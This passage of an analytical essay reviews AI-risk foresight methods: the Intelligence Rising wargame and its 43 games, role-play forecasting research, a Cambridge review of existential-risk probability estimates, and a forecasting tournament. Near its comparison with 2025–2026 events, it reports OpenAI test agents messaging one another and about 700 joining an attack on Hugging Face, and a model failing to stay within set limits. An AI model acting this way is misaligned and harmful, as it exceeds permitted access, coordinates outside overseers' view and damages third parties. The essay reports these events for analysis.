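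In the next round, the American team plays this new president. It must turn the agreement on inspections into a treaty, deal with the propaganda and answer Alphabet's request for help finding the hackers, but it has only two actions. If it leaves the hacking until later, it may sign a treaty with China before it learns who the hackers were.

### Where the facilitator decides the result

Even with the dice, much of that turn depended on the facilitator. Another facilitator might have ruled that one success in three was not enough to get past Alphabet's security, or that the Americans would have detected the hack, or might have kept the propaganda out of the election. Any of these rulings would have changed the problems the teams faced in the next round.

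Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators still have to make many judgements on the spot, because most decisions in the game are open-ended policy actions. They say that facilitators have differed over how to handle a government's attempt to nationalise a company. One facilitator might reasonably let a popular president take over Alphabet in a single round, while another might expect years of lawsuits. If the company was about to build AGI, the facilitator's decision could determine who wins.

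They also say that facilitators have differed over how to determine the safety of an advanced AI system. In the earlier example, AGI had a 60% chance of being safe. A more generous facilitator might have put it at 80% for the same safety work by the players. Alphabet's chance of winning would then have risen from 48% to 64%, and the chance that everyone loses would have fallen from 32% to 16%.

Larger wargames sometimes have a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to judge what happens, so that players have less reason to suspect the facilitator of bias. A single facilitator can run Intelligence Rising, which takes fewer people but leaves nobody to overrule a mistake. In the free-form games, the designers partly made up for this with a discussion at the end, in which the facilitator revealed what had been secret and players recorded any rulings they disagreed with, to help the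 facilitator do better next time.

### The case for role-play over written scenarios

The designers' main argument is that one person cannot easily work out how several opponents will react to one another. Someone writing a scenario about an AI treaty decides both what the treaty says and how companies try to get round it, so the scenario can include only loopholes the writer has thought of. In a game, the Alphabet team has half an hour and a strong motive to find more.

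The designers also want players to experience strategic decisions first-hand. Unlike someone reading a scenario, a player has only a few minutes to decide, with incomplete information and a rival who may be about to win. Someone who criticised others for racing to build unsafe AI, and felt sure she never would, may do the same under that pressure. She could learn more from that than from reading a warning.

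Avin and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Parson and Armstrong, consider role-play suitable when the outcome depends on several parties' decisions, the available options are unclear, large organisations may need to work together, the parties are in conflict, and there is a prospect of large changes. The future of AI meets the first four conditions fairly clearly. The prospect of large changes within the period of the game was more open to dispute in 2020. The designers acknowledge that they assumed fairly rapid progress, partly to make the game more dramatic, and say they tell players this at the end of every game.

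There is some evidence that role-play can improve predictions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to predict the decisions made in real conflicts. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the decision-makers' position. Groups who acted out the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the actual decisions.

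That evidence does not carry over easily to a game covering a decade or more. Suppose role-players could predict any one decision correctly 60% of the time, and that each decision depended on the one before. They would get ten in a row right only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰ = 0.006). A game is therefore very unlikely to follow the same path as history, even if every player is realistic. This matters less if the aim is to discover possibilities nobody had considered, since a game can do that without accurately predicting what will happen.

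Written scenarios have advantages that the designers' argument leaves out. Thousands of people can read the same scenario at little extra cost, and critics can examine its assumptions line by line. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves mention that scenarios helped the oil company Royal Dutch Shell cope with the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors did.

CSER surveys participants before and after the game, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues described the resulting evaluations as forthcoming in 2025. Even a large change in players' views would not show that role-play teaches more than a written scenario without a comparison to a similar group that spent the same four hours reading and discussing one.

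### Its place among wargames

Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish three kinds of wargame. Decision games take an hour or two and ask players how they would respond to a situation, while full-scale wargames last days and can take a year to plan. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, which falls between the two, and its main purpose is teaching.

Tabletop exercises need not involve rival teams. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played members of a Cabinet facing a simulated crisis involving AI. The exercises reached the kind of people whom Intelligence Rising has had difficulty attracting. Their format suits a government that wants to practise its own response, but because the officials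 were all on the same side, none had the job of outwitting the others.

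## What 43 games of Intelligence Rising can and cannot show

The designers of Intelligence Rising have published one study of how the game tends to unfold. Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked back on 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran all the games between them, and their co-author Alexander Saeri, who ran none, organised the collection of their views.

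Facilitators had a form to fill in after each game, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states. They completed it for 17 of the 43 games. Saeri gave the three facilitators the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each then worked alone on three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed his thinking. The three then met to group their answers, and sorted the recurring storylines and behaviours into twelve groups.

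Starting with separate lists was sensible, for the same reason that horizon scanners score issues privately before they meet. But the facilitators acknowledge that they had been swapping lessons for years, so their lists were not very independent. For the other 26 games they had to rely mainly on memory, and the earliest games were almost four years old by then. In 33 of the 43 games there was only one facilitator, so a colleague could rarely correct a faulty memory.

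The study also has almost no counts. Readers learn that something happened in "most games" or "quite a few games", but not whether that means 25 games or 40. The rankings on the 17 forms could have given rough frequencies, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report them.

### How a typical game unfolds

In the games, if companies publish all their research, they almost always start to race. They poach one another's researchers and choose projects that will help them recruit more. They spend a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety is, but put most of their own researchers on making AI more capable. They turn to safety at the last minute, or try to get governments to pay for it.

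In the games, governments fall behind and may still be dealing with disinformation and data protection when companies are already working on automating jobs on a large scale. Each new technology brings more problems, and global stability can fall from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth round.

The teams form national blocs. Players representing the Chinese government often sit with those playing Tencent, or Baidu in some games, and plan their moves together without being told to. American companies usually side with their government too, but they deceive it more often. Theft of AI secrets is among the most common events, and players who neglect security often find out only near the end that a rival has copied their work. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories. Such disruption tends to slow AI development without stopping it.

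In quite a few games, a bloc that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from building radically transformative AI. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party broke the agreement.

Often, several teams develop radically transformative AI in the same final round. Each team rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending for everyone. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of building a safe system:

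Two teams: 0.8² = 64% chance that both systems are safe  
Three teams: 0.8³ = 51% chance that all three are safe

A tie is therefore more dangerous than a clear win, even if every team has done the same safety work.

### What the rules produce and what the players choose

A pattern in the games that follows from the rules is not evidence of how real companies and governments would behave, so the table separates what the designers and facilitators supplied from what the players decided.

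| Pattern | What the rules or the facilitator supplied | What the players decided |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments | Companies race ahead unless governments act early | Governments seldom acted early |
| Companies race one another | No shared victory; successful research can bring more researchers or money | Companies seldom agreed to slow down |
| Espionage | Secret actions; a cyber score that can win the game | Which rivals to steal from, and when |
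| National blocs | American and Chinese teams; easier nationalisation in China | Chinese teams planned together without instructions |
| Broken agreements | A secret question to each party about whether it will comply | At least one party usually defected |
| Deploying AI despite safety concerns | Victory for a team that deploys it safely | No team waited |

The rules explain much of the racing, the espionage and the slowness of governments. Broken agreements reflect both the rules and the players' choices. Under an optional rule, the facilitator secretly asks each party to a signed agreement whether it will comply or try to defect. The player decides, but even someone who had never thought of cheating now has to consider it. There might be fewer defections if the facilitator didn't ask.

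Some findings come from the facilitators' own rulings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that complete nationalisation of AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West. However, they made American governments pass extra checks before nationalising a company, to represent opposition in Congress or a challenge in court. Their view of the two countries is reasonable, but the games cannot confirm it. They also find it "unacceptable" that humanity's survival usually depended on a dice roll, which they had added to the game themselves.

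The last decision in the game is whether to deploy radically transformative AI. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team waited, although many players knew about AI safety and had spoken about its importance during the game. This is unlikely to be due to chance. If such teams waited 7% of the time, the chance of 40 teams in a row declining to wait would be about 5% (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05).

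But these players were near the end of a four-hour game and probably wanted to see how it ended. Waiting could lose them the game, while a real company that waits a year may still be in business. Players were sometimes more careful earlier in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that pausing research before anyone reached AGI often led to better outcomes, though they add that this may be less realistic.

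The players' choices also depend on what they believe about the people they are playing. In the games, China was usually more predictable than the United States and took AI safety at least as seriously. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. This result therefore shows how such people imagine the Chinese government. Similarly, games tended to end badly after a Republican president replaced a Democrat, but players varied widely in how they portrayed the new president.

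The designers could separate the effects of the rules from those of the players' choices by changing one rule at a time. For example, they could randomly assign groups of players to 20 games with a shared victory and 20 without. If companies raced in 18 of the games without a shared victory and only 7 of those with one, the victory rule would explain much of the racing.

### The designers' defence

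Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They point out that the three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Players tended to be young, educated and affluent, and word of mouth mostly brought in groups already interested in AI. Clients paid for 22 of the 43 games, which gave the facilitators a modest financial interest, though they often waived their fees.

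In their defence, they say that the players' knowledge made the games more realistic. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training for such work, and in a further 14, at least a couple of players were working in the field or training for it. This is a fair point about companies, because someone who works at an AI company should have a good idea of what it could do next. It applies less to governments, because knowing how to train a language model does little to prepare someone to play a president.

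They also argue that four teams are enough for a plausible story, because a few companies and governments hold most of the power over AI. In the early free-form games, teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate it directly had few options and rarely affected the outcome. But the facilitator decided what those teams could achieve, so this is weak evidence that such actors would not matter in reality. The Netherlands, for example, can restrict exports of the machines that make the most advanced chips.

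The games are more convincing as a source of possibilities. A single game can reveal a weakness in a plan, even if its players are unrepresentative. In some games, companies and governments expecting an attack pooled their cyber defences, and a rival still stole their research. An official planning a joint defence could check her plan for the same weakness without knowing how often it occurred in the 43 games.

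Gruetzemacher and colleagues' recommendations go well beyond this. They suggest that governments explore nationalising AI companies early, so that they do not have to do it in a hurry, and consider strict regulation before there is compelling evidence of harm. Both proposals may be right, but the case for them has to come mainly from outside the game.

### Role-play as a way to predict decisions

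There is better evidence that role-play can predict real decisions, at least one at a time. Much of it comes from the forecasting researcher Kesten Green. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played how their competitors would behave in a new market. The result was so far from what they expected that they ignored it. A manager later said the role-play had correctly predicted what happened, and that ignoring it had cost the company money.

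Green tested the method on six real conflicts. Students acted out the parties to each conflict, and he compared their decisions with the real ones. Other students and experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, predicted the decisions without role-playing. The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the other students 28%.

Other researchers suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better, so he added three of the types that they seemed to prefer. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, combined these with five of the original six. The figures are the percentage of correct predictions:

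| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company's managers disagree over an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
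| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players did best in every conflict, although they were only students. More experienced game theorists were no more accurate than less experienced ones. When Green combined the role-players' predictions for each conflict, the result was right in seven of the eight.

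J. Scott Armstrong's review, *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020), reports similar results. Across five real conflicts, 56% of 143 role-play predictions were right, compared with 16% of 172 predictions by unaided experts. This is not an independent check, because Armstrong worked with Green and had first used three of the same conflicts in his own research.

These results support Intelligence Rising in one respect, because they suggest that players need not be ministers to predict what ministers will do. But Green's role-players predicted one decision, from three to six options, in a dispute that already existed, whereas players of Intelligence Rising make a long series of open-ended decisions about technologies that do not exist yet. Armstrong also found that role-play works best when two parties are in conflict, and Intelligence Rising usually has four parties.

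Combining the results of the 43 games would help less than combining Green's predictions did. His groups shared little more than a description of the conflict, so their mistakes could partly cancel out. The games shared their rules and a small group of facilitators. If the rules encourage a race, they do so in all 43 games, so averaging the results would not remove the bias.

CSER could use role-play as Green did. Ten separate groups could act out China's response to a specific American proposal to inspect data centres, each choosing from a list of possible responses. The most common choice would be a prediction, which somebody could check if the United States ever made the proposal.

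### How the games compare with events in 2025 and 2026

The following comparison is informal and is not from a published study. A pattern counts as a match if, between January 2025 and early October 2026, a leading government or AI company did what players in its position usually did. It counts as contradicted if one of them faced a similar choice and did the opposite. Hindsight makes it easy to pick events that fit, and even a clear match means little if the pattern was already obvious in 2020.

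The evidence on races between companies is mixed. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Players running companies often behaved similarly. But in September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within the limits OpenAI set for it in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. No team in the games chose to delay at the last step, but the stakes at that step were higher than those OpenAI faced, and OpenAI can still release its model later.

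Slow, reactive government is a better match, at least for the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord came more than two months after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that governments were also slow to regulate cars and social media, so expecting the same of AI took little foresight.

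The effect of changing presidents matched the games at first. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. Two months later, Gruetzemacher told Axios that a new US administration could greatly change the AI race and was already doing so. In the games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president also tended to destroy trust between governments. Yet in September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

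It is too early to say whether real agreements are as fragile as those in the games. Players broke promises to slow down or to build AI jointly, but the dialogue commits the two governments only to talk. The White House accord may provide an earlier test, because outsiders could check whether each company appoints an auditor.

The attack on Hugging Face does not fit any of the twelve groups of patterns. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the roughly 1,200 agents in a test of their hacking ability, but they exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. In the facilitators' patterns, people order the hacking, and the safety of the AI itself matters mainly at the end. The technology tree did include automated discovery of security flaws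 and autonomous cyber weapons, so the designers had anticipated the capability better than the way it went wrong.

The designers also deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected in reality, and they say the faster pace turned out to be more accurate. This is plausible but hard for anyone else to check, because the published examples of technology cards carry no dates and dice rolls determine when a team succeeds. The designers could let others test the claim properly by publishing the 2020 technology tree with the year they had expected each technology to arrive.

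Other parts of the design are more dated. The tree has separate lanes for language and for learning by trial and error, but companies now use trial and error to train language models. The company teams in the 43 games were mostly large firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. In September 2026, an Anthropic model topped a widely used index, according to Artificial Analysis in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had already conceded that start-ups were producing the best AI products.

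### What players learn

The designers intended the game mainly for teaching, but there is little evidence of what it teaches. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk surveys players, observes play and uses facilitators' assessments, and it has promised publications based on all three "shortly". In 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues said a separate study of the game's influence on players, using surveys and interviews, was under way. No such evaluation appears to have come out yet.

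The only evidence so far is the facilitators' impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. They report that players can change their beliefs a great deal and often come to see transformative AI as a real possibility, and that many learn how easily other people's actions can upset a plan. Players tend to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first rounds, and more about catastrophe later. But the technology tree makes more dangerous AI available as the game goes on, so the players may just be responding to the game. Nobody has shown that their worries last into the following week.

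Even a lasting change of belief might show only that the game is persuasive. The designers sped up AI progress in the game partly so that players would conclude that real progress might be faster than they had expected. A survey finding that players had reached this conclusion would show that the design worked, but would not show that they understood AI any better. The facilitators also had to deal with players who doubted that one company could become rich enough to control the future. They discuss this doubt as a possible misconception but allow that the players may be right.

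The facilitators' views have changed too. After years of running the game, they are much more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that Western countries keep their autonomy. They may have learned something real about how rivals behave under pressure, but they learned it from a game they had designed, in which attacking the leader is sometimes the only way to avoid losing.

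A more useful evaluation would test what players can do. Before and after the game, they could read a draft AI treaty and list the ways a company might get round it. Independent experts would judge how many of the loopholes were realistic, without knowing which lists came from before the game. A comparison group that spent the time reading about AI treaties could take the same test. Repeating the test six months later would show whether any improvement lasted.

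## The Cambridge review of probabilities for existential hazards

People who have to choose which dangers to spend money on often want to know the probability of a catastrophe, which horizon scans and role-playing games do not give. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed for CSER how researchers had estimated such probabilities. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) had earlier complained that no estimate of the risk of human extinction used a rigorous and suitable method.

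The review grew out of a 2018 working paper by Rowe and Beard, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, which explains how they found the estimates. They searched a reading list on existential risk, the bibliography of a 2015 report on twelve global risks, and an early version of a semi-automated database of papers. They then followed up citations and asked colleagues. This search probably favoured estimates that people in the field already knew. The final review covers 66 sources and 13 kinds of hazard.

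In 45% of the sources, the estimate rested at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on artificial intelligence.

### Ten methods and four criteria

Beard and colleagues group the methods into four families. One family, analytical arguments, uses almost no evidence about particular dangers. The best known of these is the doomsday argument. If your place among all the humans who will ever live is random, there is a 95% chance that at least 5% of them have already been born, which limits how many are still to come. Estimates from different versions range from a chance of under 2.5% that humanity dies out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it does so within a century.

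Modelling methods range from extrapolating from past disasters to adapting large climate models. Subjective methods use one expert's opinion or the average answer to a survey. Structured methods also use opinions but are designed to improve on them, for example by giving more weight to people with a good record or by letting people bet. One group of structured methods, "enhanced solicitation", includes the Delphi technique and the IDEA protocol.

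The review rates each method from Very Low to High on four criteria: whether it makes good use of the limited evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, whether a small research group could use it (accessibility), and whether its results help people make and explain decisions (utility).

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
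| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large models | High | High | Very Low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinions | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
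| Enhanced solicitation | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method is best in every respect, and Beard and colleagues advise researchers to choose according to their resources and purpose. They are more critical of how people use the methods. Researchers often repeat poor estimates when better ones exist, such as a figure for supervolcanic eruptions that many volcanologists consider too pessimistic. The review also gives examples of opinions offered without clear reasoning, including one from Martin Rees, a founder of CSER, who wrote in 2003 that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation would survive the century.

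The ratings are themselves informal opinions. In 2018, Rowe and Beard rated extrapolation High for rigour and individual opinion High for handling uncertainty. Two years later, those ratings had fallen to Low and Very Low. The criteria had changed slightly, but shifts this large suggest that other reviewers could easily have produced a different table.

### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

When a disaster has never happened, researchers can look at how often smaller ones occur and assume that the pattern continues. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie did this for terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons. They assumed that death tolls follow a power law, in which a tenfold rise in deaths always reduces the frequency by the same factor. With the exponent they used, 0.5, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is:

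x^(−0.5) = 1 ÷ √x

This gives 10% for 100 deaths, 1% for 10,000 deaths and 0.0014% for 5 billion deaths. They also assumed that there would be one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks killing over 5 billion people would eventually lead to extinction. The annual risk of extinction is then 0.00014%, or about one in 700,000.

The answer is very sensitive to the exponent. With 0.4 instead of 0.5, the risk would be about one in 76,000, and with 0.6 it would be about one in 6.6 million. These exponents give fairly similar predictions for small attacks, so a short record might not be enough to distinguish between them. And the record can't show whether the pattern continues up to billions of deaths, because no attack has come close to that size. The calculation also relies on the one-in-ten chance of extinction, which is a guess.

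A short record can also mislead by containing no disasters. Suppose an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. The chance of no impact in 100 years is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67%, so someone who relied on a century of data would probably conclude that the danger was smaller than it is. Counting near misses would help, though researchers would then have to decide what counts as one. Our record can't include human extinction, however high the risk has been, a problem known as the "anthropic shadow".

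Past frequencies also become less relevant as conditions change. Safer laboratories may make accidental outbreaks less likely, while air travel and crowded cities may make natural outbreaks more dangerous.

### Combining the steps to a catastrophe

Another approach is to divide an unprecedented event into steps, some of which have happened before. Rowe and Beard describe how Martin Hellman did this in 2008 for a nuclear war arising from something like the Cuban missile crisis:

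| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous confrontation begins | 0.06 a year | Three in 50 years |
| It becomes a crisis like that of 1962 | 1/3 | One of the three did |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 0.1 to 0.5 | Estimates by people involved in 1962 |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 0.1 to 0.5 | President Kennedy's and his defence secretary's estimates |

Lowest: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year  
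Highest: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year

Over a century, these come to about 2% and 39%.

Hellman left out some confrontations, including the Berlin crisis of 1961, because he did not want to seem alarmist. Beard and colleagues criticise this as cherry-picking, but counting two more confrontations that stopped short of a Cuban-style crisis would not have changed his result. The first probability would have risen to 5/50 and the second would have fallen to 1/5, leaving their product at 1/50. The first two steps therefore amount to counting one Cuban-style crisis in 50 years, and including Berlin would have mattered only if he had judged it as serious as Cuba.

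The last two steps matter more, and they have never happened. The participants' estimates for the third went as low as 0.01. Hellman raised the bottom of the range to 0.1 because they gave their estimates before the West knew about Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. That is a sensible reason, but the change raised his lowest result tenfold.

A fault tree extends this approach to events that can come about in several ways. An analyst starts with the catastrophe and works backwards. Where several things must all happen, they meet at an "and" gate, and where any one is enough, they meet at an "or" gate. Suppose that during a crisis a country would launch its missiles by mistake if both its radar and its satellites gave a false alarm, or if a submarine commander acted without orders. Each false alarm has a 10% chance and a rogue launch has a 0.5% chance. If all three are independent:

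Both false alarms = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%  
Mistaken launch = 1 − (0.99 × 0.995) = 1.5%

Now suppose both warning systems use the same faulty software, so that when the radar gives a false alarm, the satellites have a 50% chance of giving one too. The chance of both rises to 5%, and the chance of a mistaken launch to 5.5%. A Bayesian network can represent this kind of connection better than a fault tree, but somebody still has to supply the 50%. Engineers can look up how often pumps of the same kind have failed together, but nobody has comparable data on nuclear wars. The analyst also implicitly gives a probability of zero to any route to war they have not thought of.

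Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to estimate the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their 90% range was 0.001% to 7%. Rowe and Beard argue that a risk this uncertain, which could be as high as 7% a year, deserves more attention than one known to be small.

Estimates made using the same steps can differ widely. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that a laboratory accident would start an influenza pandemic by multiplying the chance of an infected worker by the chance that the infection would spread. They got 0.05% to 0.6% for each full-time worker per year. Ron Fouchier used the same steps but allowed for extra safety measures, and got at most about one in 300 billion. He assumed that some of these measures made the work at least ten times safer, though he said that nobody knew the true figure.

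Such a tiny probability is credible only if the reasoning behind it is almost certainly right. If there were a one in a thousand chance that Fouchier was wrong and the lowest of the other estimates was correct, the risk would be at least 0.001 × 0.0005, or one in 2 million, which is over 100,000 times his figure.

### Baum's reply and the authors' answer

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, replied to the review in 2020. He was one of Barrett's co-authors on the accidental-war estimate. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* summarises his argument, which adds to the review more than it criticises it.

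Baum points out that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event has to be to count as one. The calculation therefore has two parts:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severity reaches the threshold, given the event)

The second part depends largely on how well the survivors cope, and studying that takes different expertise from studying how wars start. The estimate can also change with the choice of threshold. The 2015 report on twelve risks put the chance of a nuclear war within 100 years that could set off the collapse of civilisation at 5%. For a war that killed everyone or from which civilisation never recovered, it gave 0.005%, a thousand times less. Quoting either figure as "the risk of nuclear war" is misleading because each covers only wars that meet its threshold.

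He also noticed that in the review's ratings, better methods tend to be harder to use. When the ratings are converted to numbers from 0 to 3, the correlation between accessibility and the total for the other three criteria is about −0.86, which supports his observation. The clearest exception is weighted averaging, which is hard to use but still scores poorly.

Finally, Baum questions whether researchers always need to quantify a risk. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers often care more about what they learn from the analysis than about the final figure.

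Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, broadly agreed but raised three points. They said terms such as "existential catastrophe" can be normative, meaning they involve a judgement about what is good or bad. They accepted the trade-off between rigour and accessibility but thought the field could easily improve on both. They also stressed that whether a probability claim is appropriate depends on its context.

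The disagreement over definitions is narrow, because Baum's formula works once people have agreed on a threshold. But two people could expect the same deaths and destruction from a war and still disagree about whether the survivors' future would be bad enough to count, and more data on nuclear winter would not settle that.

A small team can't build a Bayesian network in an afternoon, but it can improve a simple estimate with little effort by explaining its reasoning and giving a range. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that one hour of training in probability noticeably improved people's forecasts. They think researchers neglect such steps mainly to protect their reputations, because admitting uncertainty can make them seem less credible and showing their reasoning lets others find mistakes.

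The biggest difference is over how often numbers are needed. The original review calls quantification necessary for setting priorities and comparing risks. Baum's exception covers few cases in practice, because almost every action has a cost, and money spent on tracking asteroids cannot also pay for vaccines. But many choices need only a rough comparison. Rowe and Beard had already noted in 2018 that an insurer may need an accurate probability, while a policy-maker may only need to know which of two catastrophes is more likely.

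### When to ask experts

Experts' judgement is a poor substitute for good data. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, so there is no reason to average their guesses about it. Eliciting experts' judgement is more useful when there are no past cases or reliable models and the relevant knowledge is spread across several disciplines. It can also supply the missing steps in a fault tree. *Extinction of the human species*, a more recent review, also states that estimates of unprecedented developments often have to rely mainly on experts' subjective judgement.

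Expert elicitation depends on the experts knowing something relevant. Beard and colleagues cite Granger Morgan, an authority on the method, who warns against using it for highly ambiguous questions on which there may be no reliable expertise. Giving more weight to people who answer test questions well does not solve this problem, because nobody knows whether skill at predicting next year's events carries over to unprecedented catastrophes.

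Where elicitation is suitable, Beard and colleagues prefer structured methods to one person's opinion or a simple survey, because experts have to give reasons and can change their minds. A good interviewer can help them do both. In an unpublished exercise, David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, and many rejected the idea. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it could not happen, then had them consider what properties such a disease would need. They reached a reasonable degree of consensus, and the one expert who still thought it impossible now gave a reason, that public health measures would always be enough. But an interviewer who challenges only the sceptics may produce a consensus by wearing them down.

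Structured discussion may lead people to agree just to avoid conflict, or to move towards more extreme views. A panel that fails to agree is still useful, since the spread of its answers shows how uncertain the experts are. Tonn and Stiefel suggested giving a panel the results of all the other methods before asking for its judgement. Beard and colleagues objected that this could blend quite different perspectives into one and lose what was distinctive in each.

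### What an estimate has to report

The review and the exchange with Baum imply that a usable estimate needs at least the following:

- the event, how severe it must be, and the period covered;
- what the experts assumed about future precautions, such as that governments will do about as much as they do now;
- who the experts were, how the organisers chose them, and how they combined the answers;
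- the experts' reasons, and how uncertain they were;
- what the estimate was for.

The last item matters because people often keep using estimates after their original purpose has passed. The economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change implied a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the century. According to Rowe and Beard, Stern chose this figure to justify the highest discount rate (the rate at which economists reduce the value of future benefits) he thought defensible. He was not trying to predict extinction, so quoting the figure as a prediction misuses it.

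Organisers should also publish each expert's answers, because the group's medians can be misleading when somebody combines them. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI, and the chance that it would then cause human extinction:

| | AI arrives | Extinction if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Expert 2 | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
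| Expert 3 | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Median | 80% | 30% | 1.5% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 24%, but the median expert puts the overall risk at 1.5%. Someone who sees only the first two medians cannot tell that the two figures differ.

Beard and colleagues recommend reporting probability and confidence separately, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, to show how far readers should trust a number. The panel might call an outcome "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, but with only "medium confidence" because the evidence is limited or experts disagree. An asteroid and an untried technology could each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but new research would be much more likely to change the figure for the technology.

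## Forecasting tournaments on existential risk and AI

The probabilities in the Cambridge review came from separate studies with different methods and thresholds. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, put the same questions to two groups and had them argue about the answers. The team that ran it became the Forecasting Research Institute and was led by Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who studies forecasting. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

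According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed four stages to reward both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's summary of its forecasts and arguments.

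A catastrophe meant an event that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the readers' discussion beneath it give these median forecasts:

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
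| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction through nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

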